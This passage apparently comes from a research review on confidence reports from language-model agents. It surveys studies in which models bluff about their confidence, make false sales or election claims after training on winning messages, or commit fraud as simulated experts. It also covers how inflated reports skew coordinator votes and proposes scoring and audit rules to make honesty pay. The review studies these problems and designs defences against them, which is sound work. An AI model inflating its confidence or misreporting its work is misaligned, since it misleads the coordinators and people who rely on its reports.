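Other experiments measure whether a competitor's claims are true rather than how confident it is. According to *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), studies repeatedly find that marketplace agents behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge. Most of these experiments use a prompt to create the incentive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win.

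El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message. GPT-4o compared new messages with the source text and flagged false or misleading claims.

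| Type of claim | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on audience thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
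| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in one model, and the other model's rate fell. The sales results are based on few cases. Across 1,024 products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about nine to about 15, although its trained versions beat the original by at most half a percentage point in head-to-head contests. The absolute changes are small, but they occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

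The training could reward false claims even though no one asked for them, because the audience saw only the messages and could not check them. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. If such details attract buyers, the training reinforces them whether or not they are true. Agents could learn to report higher confidence in the same way if developers trained them on the answers a coordinator selected, unless correctness also affected the reward.

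Dishonest sellers can also prosper when buyers ignore useful evidence. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers in markets where the expert knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, as a car mechanic often does. Over repeated rounds, experts got away with widespread fraud because customers seemed to respond mostly to prices. The experts were less dishonest when the researchers gave them preferences that included other people's welfare.

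*Agent Bazaar* (2026) tested buyers in a simulated used-car market where the experimenters assigned some of the 12 sellers to advertise poor cars as better ones. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyers, which ran on leading commercial models, did not use this difference systematically, but they still avoided many bad offers. When nine of the 12 sellers were deceptive, those nine took only 10% to 17% of the revenue.

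### Talk that helps despite conflict

Communication can be valuable even when agents want different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied pairs of agents that shared a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent earned points from private projects that required certain combinations of resources. Each could send up to five messages before both chose their purchases at the same time. If together they asked for more of any resource than the pool held, both got nothing.

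In the games with the most conflict, the best joint total was half of what the agents could have earned if each had planned without the other. Pairs that could not talk reached 18.0% of the best joint total, while pairs that talked reached 63.2%. Agents also stayed within the supply more often when they talked, in 69.5% of these rounds compared with 21.8%. When the agents' best plans were compatible, talking still raised their joint earnings from 56.8% to 87.2% of the maximum.

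The penalty for asking for too much gave both agents a reason to coordinate. Suppose the pool has ten units of stone and each agent wants six. Each would prefer the other to ask for less, but both do better with any split that fits the pool than with requests that exceed it. An agent that misleads its partner about what it will take therefore risks losing its own reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues found something similar when they changed their negotiation game so that silence hurt both sides. Agents competing for two fixed places do not share this risk, since one agent's false report can win it a place at a rival's expense.

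Talking did not make agreements reliable. In 41.7% of the rounds where agents asked for too much, they had abandoned an agreement. A language model applied this label, and its labels matched those of human raters moderately well. Sometimes an agent seemed to forget a split it had proposed, and other times it noticed a more profitable plan and switched to it. Yao and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate failures of shared understanding from deliberate defection, much as a coordinator has to separate misjudgment from misreporting. In one pairing, showing each agent the other's projects barely reduced the rate of abandoned agreements, from 14.8% to 13.8% of all rounds.

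### Disposition or obedience

A model that inflates its confidence in an experiment may be following its instructions. Arghal and colleagues told their model to maximize its payoff and described it as "STRATEGIC", explaining that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. Bluffing was therefore often the correct way to follow the instructions. The result shows that the model will distort its reports when it has such a goal, but not that a model told only to solve a task would adopt that goal by itself.

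The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Arghal and colleagues compared five versions, and the rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%. In 20 matched settings, adding a question about what the user would do lowered the rate by about 21 percentage points. When a sixth version gave the payoffs but didn't explain what the user wanted, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent had to report the opposite of the truth, so it understated its confidence on easy tasks. The researchers left this version out of their results, so the near absence of understatement depends partly on how they explained the game.

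Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that the incentive itself matters, because they had the same models report on the same search results with and without a reward for being selected. But their prompts stated the payoffs too. Neither experiment tested agents that were competing for selection but had been instructed to report their confidence honestly. That would be closer to an ordinary pipeline, where the developer wants accurate reports and may never mention that higher reported confidence gets an agent selected.

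In the study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models told to be accurate and honest sent much the same messages as models told to maximize their payoff. Both groups could see the payoff rule, and most of their messages included the bias. El and Zou's training results are more relevant to disposition because their models learned from which messages won and were instructed to be truthful. However, El and Zou measured false claims about products, candidates and news, not confidence reports.

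The table shows which models the experiments used as senders or negotiators and how each incentive reached them.

| Study | Models | Source of the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Prompt to maximize fees |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Payoffs stated in the prompt |
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Kimi-K3 | Payoffs stated in the prompt |
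| El and Zou | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Training on winning messages |
| Yao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Qwen 3.5 Flash | Points for completed projects |

The two experiments on confidence reports cover only four models, none of them from Anthropic or Google. Stronger models could exaggerate more or less than these did. They may predict a receiver's response more accurately, which would have led to more bluffing in the Confidence Game. They may also recognize when a receiver will see through an exaggeration, which removes the reason to exaggerate. In a contest for two places, however, a better reasoner would still find that a small lie near the cutoff improves its chances of being chosen.

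## Multi-agent pipelines: what happens when self-assessments are combined

The experimenters in the last section built a reward for high confidence into a prompt or a training run. Agents in most pipelines are never told of such a reward, but a program still combines their reports and acts on the result. Agents with no motive to mislead can still send it false reports because they misjudge themselves. The harm those reports do depends on how the program combines them.

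### Four uses of a confidence report

A coordinator with several answers to one question can weight each agent's vote by its reported confidence. Armstrong's coordinator adds up the confidence behind each distinct answer and picks the answer with the largest total. A coordinator can instead pick the answer with the highest single confidence report, as Lin and Hooi (2025) do in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* after two language models debate a question.

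Reports can also determine where work goes next. In Fan and colleagues' system, the downstream agent uses the upstream agent's reported confidence to decide whether to build on an answer or check it. Finally, a pipeline can set a threshold. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that would automatically accept a coding agent's work when its estimated chance of success is high and send the rest to a human reviewer. A threshold can also determine when agents stop working or discussing.

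Inflated confidence reports can affect a coordinator that picks the highest report differently from one that accepts all work reported above a threshold. If all agents inflate by the same rule and the rule preserves their order, the highest report still belongs to the best candidate, but too much work passes the threshold. If only one agent inflates, the threshold fails only for that agent's work, but a coordinator that picks the highest report may choose that agent every time.

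### One false report in a weighted vote

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. Two of them are right 60% of the time and the third 80% of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best voting weights for agents of known accuracy. An agent that is right with probability *p* on a question with *K* possible answers should get the weight

ln((*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*))

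With two possible answers, this is the logarithm of the agent's odds of being right. The weaker agents get 0.41 each and the stronger one gets 1.39. Even together, the weaker agents can't outvote the stronger one, so the group follows it and is right 80% of the time.

If one of the weaker agents reports 0.95, its weight rises to 2.94, more than the other two agents' combined 1.79. Its answer then always wins, and accuracy falls to 60%. If all three agents report 0.95, their weights are equal and the result is a majority vote. All three are right 28.8% of the time and exactly two are right 45.6% of the time, so accuracy is 74.4%.

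A smaller exaggeration may do no harm, because the weaker agent can report anything up to about 0.73 without changing the result. Between 0.73 and 0.86, its report turns the vote into a simple majority, and above 0.86 the weaker agent decides every question alone.

The table compares this rule with picking the highest report and with Armstrong's rule, a vote weighted by the reported confidence itself.

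| Reports | Log-odds vote | Highest report wins | Vote weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 74.4% |
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.80 | 60% | 60% | 74.4% |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 74.4% | 66.7% | 74.4% |

In the last column, the weights are so close together that no agent can outvote the other two. This protects the group from a single inflated report, but the group also gains nothing from honest ones. Log-odds weights have no upper limit, so they let the group benefit most from good reports but are also the easiest to exploit.

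False reports also distort the coordinator's own confidence. When all three agents report honestly and agree, the coordinator adds up their log-odds and gets a confidence of 0.90, which is correct. If all three report 0.95 and agree, it gets more than 0.999, although the true figure is still 0.90. If only one agent inflates its report and it disagrees with both of the others, the coordinator puts the chance that this agent is right at 0.76, but the true chance is 0.20. A rule that sent answers with confidence below 0.75 to a human would not send this one.

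### Confidence that ranks models in the wrong order

Armstrong found that models' confidence reports can be poor even when nobody rewards inflated confidence. Eighteen models wrote programs for BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks, and reported their confidence. Models with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tests (correlation −0.69). When one model solved a task and another failed it, the more confident model was the successful one only 42.4% of the time.

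A vote weighted by the raw reports picked a working program for 13.9% of the tasks. After Armstrong's coordinator rescaled each model's reports using its track record, the figure rose to 27.9%. The raw vote tied on 78.5% of tasks, and some of its failures came from how it broke those ties, but the gain was still about 13 percentage points with random tie-breaking. On HumanEval, an easier set of tasks, both votes succeeded about 95% of the time.

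Rescaling depends on seeing outcomes for the whole group. Armstrong also tested a coordinator that moved from easier coding tasks to BigCodeBench and then learned only whether the model with the highest corrected confidence was right. Its calibration error was 30 to 34 percentage points higher than with full feedback. A pipeline that discards the losing answers without testing them would have the same problem.

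Confidence can also fail to rank several attempts by a single model. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares confidence-weighted votes with simple majority votes for three training methods. Weighting changed accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 percentage points. The model that lost accuracy used only a few distinct confidence values, so its weights carried almost no information. A model that reports 0.9 for every attempt at an easy question and 0.4 for every attempt at a hard one may be well calibrated, but its reports can't help a coordinator choose between attempts at the same question.

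### Debaters that both expect to win

A debate gives a simple test of overconfidence because only one side can win. If both sides judge their chances well, their estimates should add up to about 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each one.

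On average, debaters put their chance of winning at 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case. The average rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance of winning above 75%.

A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so the researchers also had models debate copies of themselves. The table gives the average ratings in each version.

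| Opponent and conditions | After opening | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different model, private ratings | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copy of itself, private ratings | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copy of itself, told its chance was 50%, private ratings | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copy of itself, both sides saw the ratings | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Prasad and Nguyen had trouble telling who won the debates because their AI judges often disagreed with each other. But the evidence of overconfidence doesn't depend on the judges, since two sides can't both have a 75% chance of winning. Asking models to consider why their opponent could win reduced the average rise in confidence to about 3 percentage points. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge their chances better.

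### Why private ratings point to misjudgment

If nobody acts on a rating, a model can't use it to gain influence, so a high private rating probably means the model misjudges its chances. Two rows of the table support this interpretation. Ratings that the opponent could see were almost the same as private ones, although a model trying to impress or intimidate its opponent should have raised them. Models that knew their chance was 50% started with an average rating of exactly 50%. In the Confidence Game, by contrast, a model often overstated its chance even though it had been told the true figure.

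The public debates are a weak test of signaling, however, because the opponent could not reward a model for seeming confident. Having an audience did not by itself inflate the ratings, but reporting to a coordinator that assigns work might.

Past incentives can also distort private ratings. Prasad and Nguyen cite research finding that training on human preferences makes models express more certainty, even when they are wrong. A model that learned this habit would overstate its confidence even in private, where it has no current motive to do so.

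A developer could separate misjudgment from signaling with three comparisons:

- Ask the same agent about the same answer with and without telling it that a high report will get its work selected. The difference between the two reports measures signaling, once the developer has allowed for how much reports vary when the agent is simply asked twice.
- Tell the agent how often it has succeeded on similar tasks. This should correct much of an honest misjudgment but leave a strategic agent's motive in place.
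- Reward low reports instead of high ones. A strategic agent should start to understate its confidence, while an agent that misjudges itself should report much the same figure as before.

Zhou and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in the contest for two places described in the last section. Agents reported higher confidence when they were rewarded for being selected.

### Confidence during group discussions

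Agents in a group discussion usually see each other's reports. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 7,300 runs in which groups of typically three, five or seven agents worked on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields. In most tasks, agents first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores before revising their own.

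On a 100-point scale, average confidence rose by 10.49 points to 89.3 in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.54 points to 93.1 in those that ended with a right one. These figures imply starting averages of about 79 and 88, so discussion narrowed the gap from roughly 9 points to 4. A coordinator would have learned more from the confidence scores the agents gave before they talked.

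Confidence started lower in the wrong discussions, so it had more room to rise. In both the wrong and the correct discussions, average confidence rose by about half the distance between its starting value and 100. The larger rise in the wrong discussions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that errors are more persuasive.

The other agents could see these scores, so an agent might have raised its score to persuade them, though the researchers didn't reward persuasion. If the agents in an ordinary debate still disagreed at the end, the moderator chose an answer based on their final answers and explanations, without seeing their confidence. Agents may also have treated agreement as evidence, which would raise their confidence without any strategy.

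Discussion still corrected more errors than it created. Groups ended up with the right answer about a third of the time when the first majority was wrong, and lost the right answer about 9% of the time when the first majority was right. Correct minorities did worse in groups of seven, where they lost in 17.7% of runs and prevailed in 2.5%, than in groups of three, where they lost in 11.4% and prevailed in 7.9%.

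Pitre and colleagues advise against using confidence alone to decide when to stop a debate. Early agreement was a better guide. Groups that agreed in the first round, before the agents had seen each other's answers, were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds. Some of this difference must come from question difficulty, since agents agree more quickly on easy questions.

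### Shared errors and communication structure

The voting example assumed that agents make independent errors. A group might instead contain one agent that is right 80% of the time and four copies of an agent that is right 60% of the time. The copies always give the same answer. Each reports 0.6 and gets a weight of 0.41, so their combined weight of 1.62 exceeds the better agent's 1.39. Adding the copies therefore lowers the group's accuracy from 80% to 60%, although every report is honest. If the four agents made independent errors, following them when they all agreed would be the right choice.

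Real agents fall between these two cases. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, built groups from four open-weight models and five prompt styles. When agents with different models and prompts answered independently, the correlation between one agent's success and another's was about 0.35. Using the same model added 0.10, but using the same prompt style added only 0.01. A coordinator that gives one model several roles may therefore get much less independent evidence than it seems to.

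Communication had a larger effect. Letting agents see each other's answers and make one revision added 0.12 to the correlation. Arranging them in a chain, in which each agent saw all the earlier answers, added 0.18. Having agents report to a central agent added only 0.01, because they could not see one another's answers.

Many pipelines treat agreement between agents as a measure of confidence, for instance by counting an answer as 70% likely to be right when 70% of the agents give it. Huang and colleagues found that agreement understated accuracy when agents worked alone on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wrong answers were spread over many numbers, so an answer given by only 40% of the agents could still be very likely to be right. They also found that agreement overstated accuracy when agents worked in a chain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions,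 because agents adopted each other's errors.

In that chain, 32% of the agents that would have been right alone gave a wrong answer, while 9% of those that would have been wrong alone gave a right one. Average accuracy hardly changed, because more agents would have been wrong alone than right. The same level of agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was correct, but a developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the chain was harmless.

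Huang and colleagues trained a program to estimate the chance that a group of agents is right by comparing the answers they gave with and without communicating. Its average calibration error was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 18.0 when they used the agents' level of agreement as the estimate. Asking a language model to read the answers and estimate the chance produced errors of more than 22 points. The trained program needs past questions with known answers and an extra run without communication. A simpler precaution is to collect every agent's answer and confidence before the agents see each other's work.

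### When sharing confidence helps

Confidence reports can improve a group's decisions if higher confidence goes with better answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a model in which an agent adds one count to an answer each time it sees that answer. An agent with three counts for the right answer and two for wrong ones puts the chance of the right answer at 0.6. If it then sees five answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, it will add, on average, three counts for the right answer and two for wrong ones. Its belief stays at 0.6 on average, so debate doesn't make the group more accurate when every answer counts equally.

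Suppose the agent now weights each answer by its reported confidence. If right answers come with an average confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the agent's belief rises to about 0.64 on average. If wrong answers come with the higher confidence, it falls to about 0.56. The proof therefore requires confidence to be positively correlated with correctness. If every agent reports 0.95, the weights are equal and the expected gain disappears. Armstrong's results on BigCodeBench show that a mixed group of models can lack this positive correlation even when the models aren't competing.

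Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to report calibrated confidence and to use the reports of others. Groups of five agents then debated for five rounds on six sets of questions. The trained groups were more accurate than a majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 1.3 percentage points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Debate without this training was less accurate than a majority vote in nine of the 12. In a separate test, where every debate started from a varied set of answers, agents trained with the calibration reward beat agents trained only to choose the best answer in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that confidence improved the results beyond the effect of extra training.

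Lin and Hooi found larger gains without training the models. They paired GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 on four sets of questions. Average accuracy over the eight combinations of model pair and question set was 72.7% when the models debated without confidence scores. It rose to 75.1% with self-reported scores and to 76.3% after the researchers recalibrated those scores with a standard statistical method, so most of the gain came without recalibration.

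Part of the gain may come from how the researchers picked the final answer. When two debaters disagreed, the researchers chose the more confident answer if they had confidence scores and chose at random if they didn't. But the individual debaters improved too. On one set of reasoning problems, Llama's own final answers were right 69.3% of the time without scores and 75.0% of the time with recalibrated scores.

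Fan and colleagues studied agents that pass work down a line instead of debating the same question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, a trained agent working alone was right 47.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a trained pair that passed on only answers and evidence. They then trained the upstream agent to attach a calibrated probability and the downstream agent to use it. To strengthen the effect, they measured which parts of the downstream agent's output became more or less likely when the probability was hidden, and gave those parts more weight in training. Across several kinds of task, pairs that shared confidence were more accurate than single agents or pairs that did not share it. The system could also use the final probability to withhold doubtful answers or send them back for checking.

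The value of a report can also depend on the agent's role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates between an agent that builds an argument and one that audits it. They measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave to their own words. This measure detected serious reasoning failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the builder but only 0.634 for the auditor, so a coordinator might need a separate correction for each role.

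None of these systems gave agents a reason to seek influence. Zhu and colleagues rewarded each agent for being right and calibrated, not for persuading others. Fan and colleagues finished training the upstream agent before they trained the downstream one, so the upstream agent could not learn which confidence figures would make the downstream agent rely on it. These results are good evidence that sharing confidence helps agents that do not compete, but the benefits might not last if agents gained from being selected. Rules that reward accurate reports are one way to try to preserve them.

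### Overstated reports of finished work

Coding agents often hand over work that looks complete but fails its tests. Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, to agents running on each of three models. A new agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that the finished code was correct. It could read the files but not run the tests.

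| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after review | AUROC before work began | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The reviewers could barely tell good work from bad. They did slightly worse than agents that had seen only the task and the existing code, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before work began because it might not find the right setting for a web browser component. After reading a tidy solution, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

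These estimates would be a poor basis for accepting work, because reviewers gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of success. A prompt that told reviewers to look for bugs reduced that share to 45%, but it about doubled the time and cost of the review.

For GPT, recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-hunting prompt cut it only to 0.30. Recalibration can't improve the ranking of solutions by reported confidence, though, so a coordinator would know that about a third of the solutions worked, but not much about which ones.

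Estimates made during the work were not much better. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, by an average of 46 percentage points when it was succeeding and 38 when it was failing. A rule that stopped an agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful attempts as well as failing ones.

Combining the models' self-assessments didn't solve the problem either. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

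The reviewers had no rival and nothing to gain from a high estimate. They also did not consistently favor their own model's work. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. This is further evidence of misjudgment, which any study of competing agents would have to subtract as a baseline.

### The lack of evidence from deployed systems

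Developers already put confidence scores into products. Prasad and Nguyen mention the coding agent Devin 2.1. In 2025 its developer, Cognition Labs, introduced scores for the agent's chance of completing a task, citing the overconfidence of coding agents. But a product announcement doesn't show how accurate the scores are or whether competition changes them.

A developer checking a deployed pipeline's records for inflated confidence reports could easily mistake honest errors for inflation. Suppose six agents each have a 0.6 chance of being right but, through honest error, are equally likely to report 0.4 or 0.8. If the coordinator picks the highest report, it gets 0.8 in 63 out of 64 cases, and the chosen agent is right 60% of the time. The selected agents look overconfident by 0.2, even though reports across the whole group average 0.6. Choosing the highest report favors agents that have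 overestimated themselves, and the effect grows with the number of agents.

To avoid this error, a developer has to score the rejected answers too. Even then, overconfidence across the whole group could come from misjudgment, from habits learned in training or from competition. The pipeline studies in this section don't separate these causes, because none varied whether agents were rewarded for reporting high confidence. Armstrong's models answered independently and weren't shown how the coordinator treated their reports, and the debaters had opponents but no prize. Zhou and colleagues varied the reward, but in an experiment where they told the agents the payoffs.

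A developer could test whether competition affects confidence reports by running two copies of the same pipeline on similar tasks. One copy would use the reports to select answers, and the other would collect them but select at random. Agents that don't learn from selection and don't know how answers are selected should report the same confidence in both. If the agents do learn from whether their answers were chosen, and their reported confidence rises only in the first copy, competition is the likely cause.

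## Payment rules and audits: attempts to make honest reports pay

Running two copies of a pipeline could show that competition inflates confidence reports, but to stop the inflation, a designer has to change what agents gain from their reports. Most proposals start from a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score and then try to account for any other incentives an agent might have.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

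The first section gave the expected Brier score of an agent that reports *r* when its chance of being right is *p*. The formula comes from averaging the two possible scores, (1 − *r*)² for a right answer and *r*² for a wrong one:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so the agent gets its best expected score only by reporting honestly. A report that is off by *d* worsens the expected score by *d*².

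This proof assumes that the agent cares only about its average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule behind the Brier score is not proper for risk-averse agents, which would accept a lower average payment for a steadier one. Suppose an agent receives 1 minus its Brier score and values each payment at its square root. If its chance of being right is 0.8, it does best by reporting about 0.74, because a less extreme report narrows the gap between its two possible payments. A designer who knows how the agent values payments can make honest reporting optimal again, in this case by squaring each payment so that the agent's square root cancels the square.

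### How a selection benefit breaks the proof

Reports can also decide which agents are selected. Zhou and colleagues analyze an agent that gains *b* from being selected and receives a Brier score with weight *w*. If the agent overstates its confidence by *d*, it loses *wd*² on average. If the overstatement carries it past the cutoff, it gains *b*, so the agent benefits from overstating whenever *b* is greater than *wd*².

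Suppose an agent with a 0.60 chance of being right must report at least 0.70 to win a place worth 1. At a weight of 1, the lie costs it only 0.01, so the weight would have to exceed 100 to make the lie unprofitable. But at a weight of 100, an agent with a 0.65 chance could still report 0.70 at a cost of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.75. No finite weight removes the incentive to lie, because the cost of a lie approaches zero as the lie gets smaller, while the place is still worth 1.

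### Setting the cutoff higher

Even when the payments are fixed, a coordinator can change its cutoff for approving work. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a single agent that is scored by a proper scoring rule and also benefits when its work is approved. The coordinator wants to approve the work whenever the agent's true chance of success is above a break-even level.

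In the paper's example, the break-even level is 0.4 and approval is worth 0.09 to an agent whose Brier score has a weight of 1. An agent at 0.4 would lose more than it gains if it overstated its confidence by more than 0.3, since 0.3² is 0.09. If the coordinator approves only reports of 0.7 or more, agents below 0.4 report honestly because the penalty for lying would exceed the value of approval. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, and those above 0.7 have no reason to lie. The coordinator therefore approves the same agents it would if it knew their true chances, and it doesn't need to know how common good and bad agents are.

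The reports are still false. A report of 0.7 could come from an agent whose true confidence is 0.45 or 0.65, and no correction can recover which it was. That does no harm if the coordinator uses the number only to approve or reject the work, but it would mislead a doctor who reads the figure and distort the result of a program that averages it with others. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their setting, any approval rule that makes the right decision about every agent also gives some agents a reason to misreport.

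A gentler rule with the opposite strengths is to approve work with a probability equal to the report. Every agent in the example then overstates its confidence by 0.045, except those too close to 1 to add that much. Anyone who knows the incentives can subtract this amount to recover the true confidence. But the coordinator approves an agent whose true confidence is 0.3 about a third of the time, although it would rather reject it every time.

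A high cutoff also stops working when approval is worth too much. An agent at 0.4 loses only 0.36 by claiming to be certain, so if approval is worth more than that, even a cutoff of 1 lets in agents below the break-even level. The coordinator can approve claims of certainty only some of the time. If approval is worth 1, approving 36% of these claims lowers the expected value of approval to 0.36. This keeps the weaker agents out, but it also turns away most of the good work.

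This analysis covers one agent facing a fixed cutoff. When several agents compete for two places, each agent's cutoff depends on its rivals' reports, so the coordinator can't simply set it at the right level.

### Canceling the benefit and charging for displacement

The rules that Zhou and colleagues tested are designed for competition of this kind. They combine four elements:

1. **Cancel the selection benefit.** The coordinator deducts from each selected agent exactly what selection is worth to it.
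2. **Charge for displacement.** Each selected agent pays for the loss in expected value that its presence causes the other agents, judged by their own reports. It also receives the value of its place if its answer turns out to be right.
3. **Audit at random.** The coordinator checks a random sample of answers, including unselected ones, and scales up the payments that depend on the results to make up for the answers it didn't check.
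4. **Score the report.** Each audited agent also receives a Brier score.

Boutilier proposed a simpler rule in 2011 that cancels the benefit and scores the report but leaves out the displacement charge and the payment for right answers. In this section, "compensated scoring" means this simpler rule, and "pivot scoring" means the full set of four elements, after the economists' name for this kind of displacement charge.

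The three agents from the first section have true chances of being right of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. If each of the two places is worth 1 and the third agent reports 0.69, it takes the second agent's place. Under pivot scoring, it pays 0.68 for displacing that agent and expects to earn 0.66 from its own answer, so it expects to lose 0.02, plus another 0.0009 on its Brier score.

| Payment rule | Third agent's expected gain from reporting 0.69 |
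|---|---|
| Selection benefit plus Brier score | +0.9991 |
| Compensated scoring | −0.0009 |
| Pivot scoring | −0.0209 |

An honest winner still expects to profit. The first agent expects to earn 0.70 but pays only 0.66, because the third agent would have had a place if the first had not taken part.

The same reasoning works for any set of reports. Apart from the score, an agent's expected payoff under pivot scoring is the total expected value of the chosen answers, minus an amount its report can't affect. This total uses the true chance for the agent's own answer and the reported chances for the others. The coordinator picks the answers with the highest total according to the reports, so an agent that reports honestly gets the coordinator to maximize this payoff.

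The score is still necessary because many reports can lead to the same selection. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent with a true chance of 0.165 would do equally well without the score by reporting anything from 0.01 to 0.36. The score makes 0.165 the only best report.

### Auditing a sample

Checking every answer would take a lot of work, but a coordinator that checks only the answers it selects learns nothing about the agents it turns down. Auditing a random sample of all answers, including rejected ones, addresses both problems. If the coordinator audits 30% of answers, it multiplies the payments that depend on the outcome by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so that each agent's average payment is the same as with full checking. The chance of an audit must not depend on an agent's report, or the agent could choose a report that makes an audit less likely.

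Auditing fewer reports makes payments more uneven, which their averages don't show. Zhou and colleagues found that, at an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full checking in a web search task and 30 times as high in the database task described at the start of the first section. In more than half of the cases, the coordinator audited none of the six agents. The variation doesn't matter to a risk-neutral agent, but a risk-averse one might distort its reports to avoid a large loss.

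### What happened when language models used the rules

Zhou and colleagues also applied both rules in the web search test, where each agent saw a table of expected payoffs before choosing its report. The first column of results shows the average gap between an agent's report and its initial confidence.

| Payment rule | Average distortion | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as honest reports | Brier score |
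|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 0.729 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 0.412 |
| Pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 0.403 |

Both compensated rules removed nearly all of the distortion. But the Brier scores under both rules are still worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always reporting 0.5, because most of these agents had poor estimates to begin with, and payment rules that stop misreporting don't make the estimates accurate.

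Because the agents had a table of payoffs, the result is limited evidence about unaided models. Under these rules, the honest report had the highest expected payoff in the table, so an agent only had to find the largest number. The researchers didn't test whether models would report honestly given only a description of the rules. Under plain scoring, models without such a table had been less strategic than the payoffs would justify, so they might also fail to work out that honesty has the highest expected payoff under a more complicated rule.

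Even with the table, pivot scoring was harder for the models to use. They chose a report with the highest payoff 86.7% of the time, compared with 93.7% under compensated scoring, and their reports were less likely to produce the same selection as honest ones. The advantage of pivot scoring is that agents lose more when their mistakes change the selection. In a separate test, a program chose each agent's report using payoff estimates with random errors added. Its reports changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under pivot scoring.

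A designer could also penalize such mistakes heavily under compensated scoring by raising the weight of the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues had to increase it about eightfold to match the results of pivot scoring. That makes the payments eight times as large and their variance from the audits 64 times as large.
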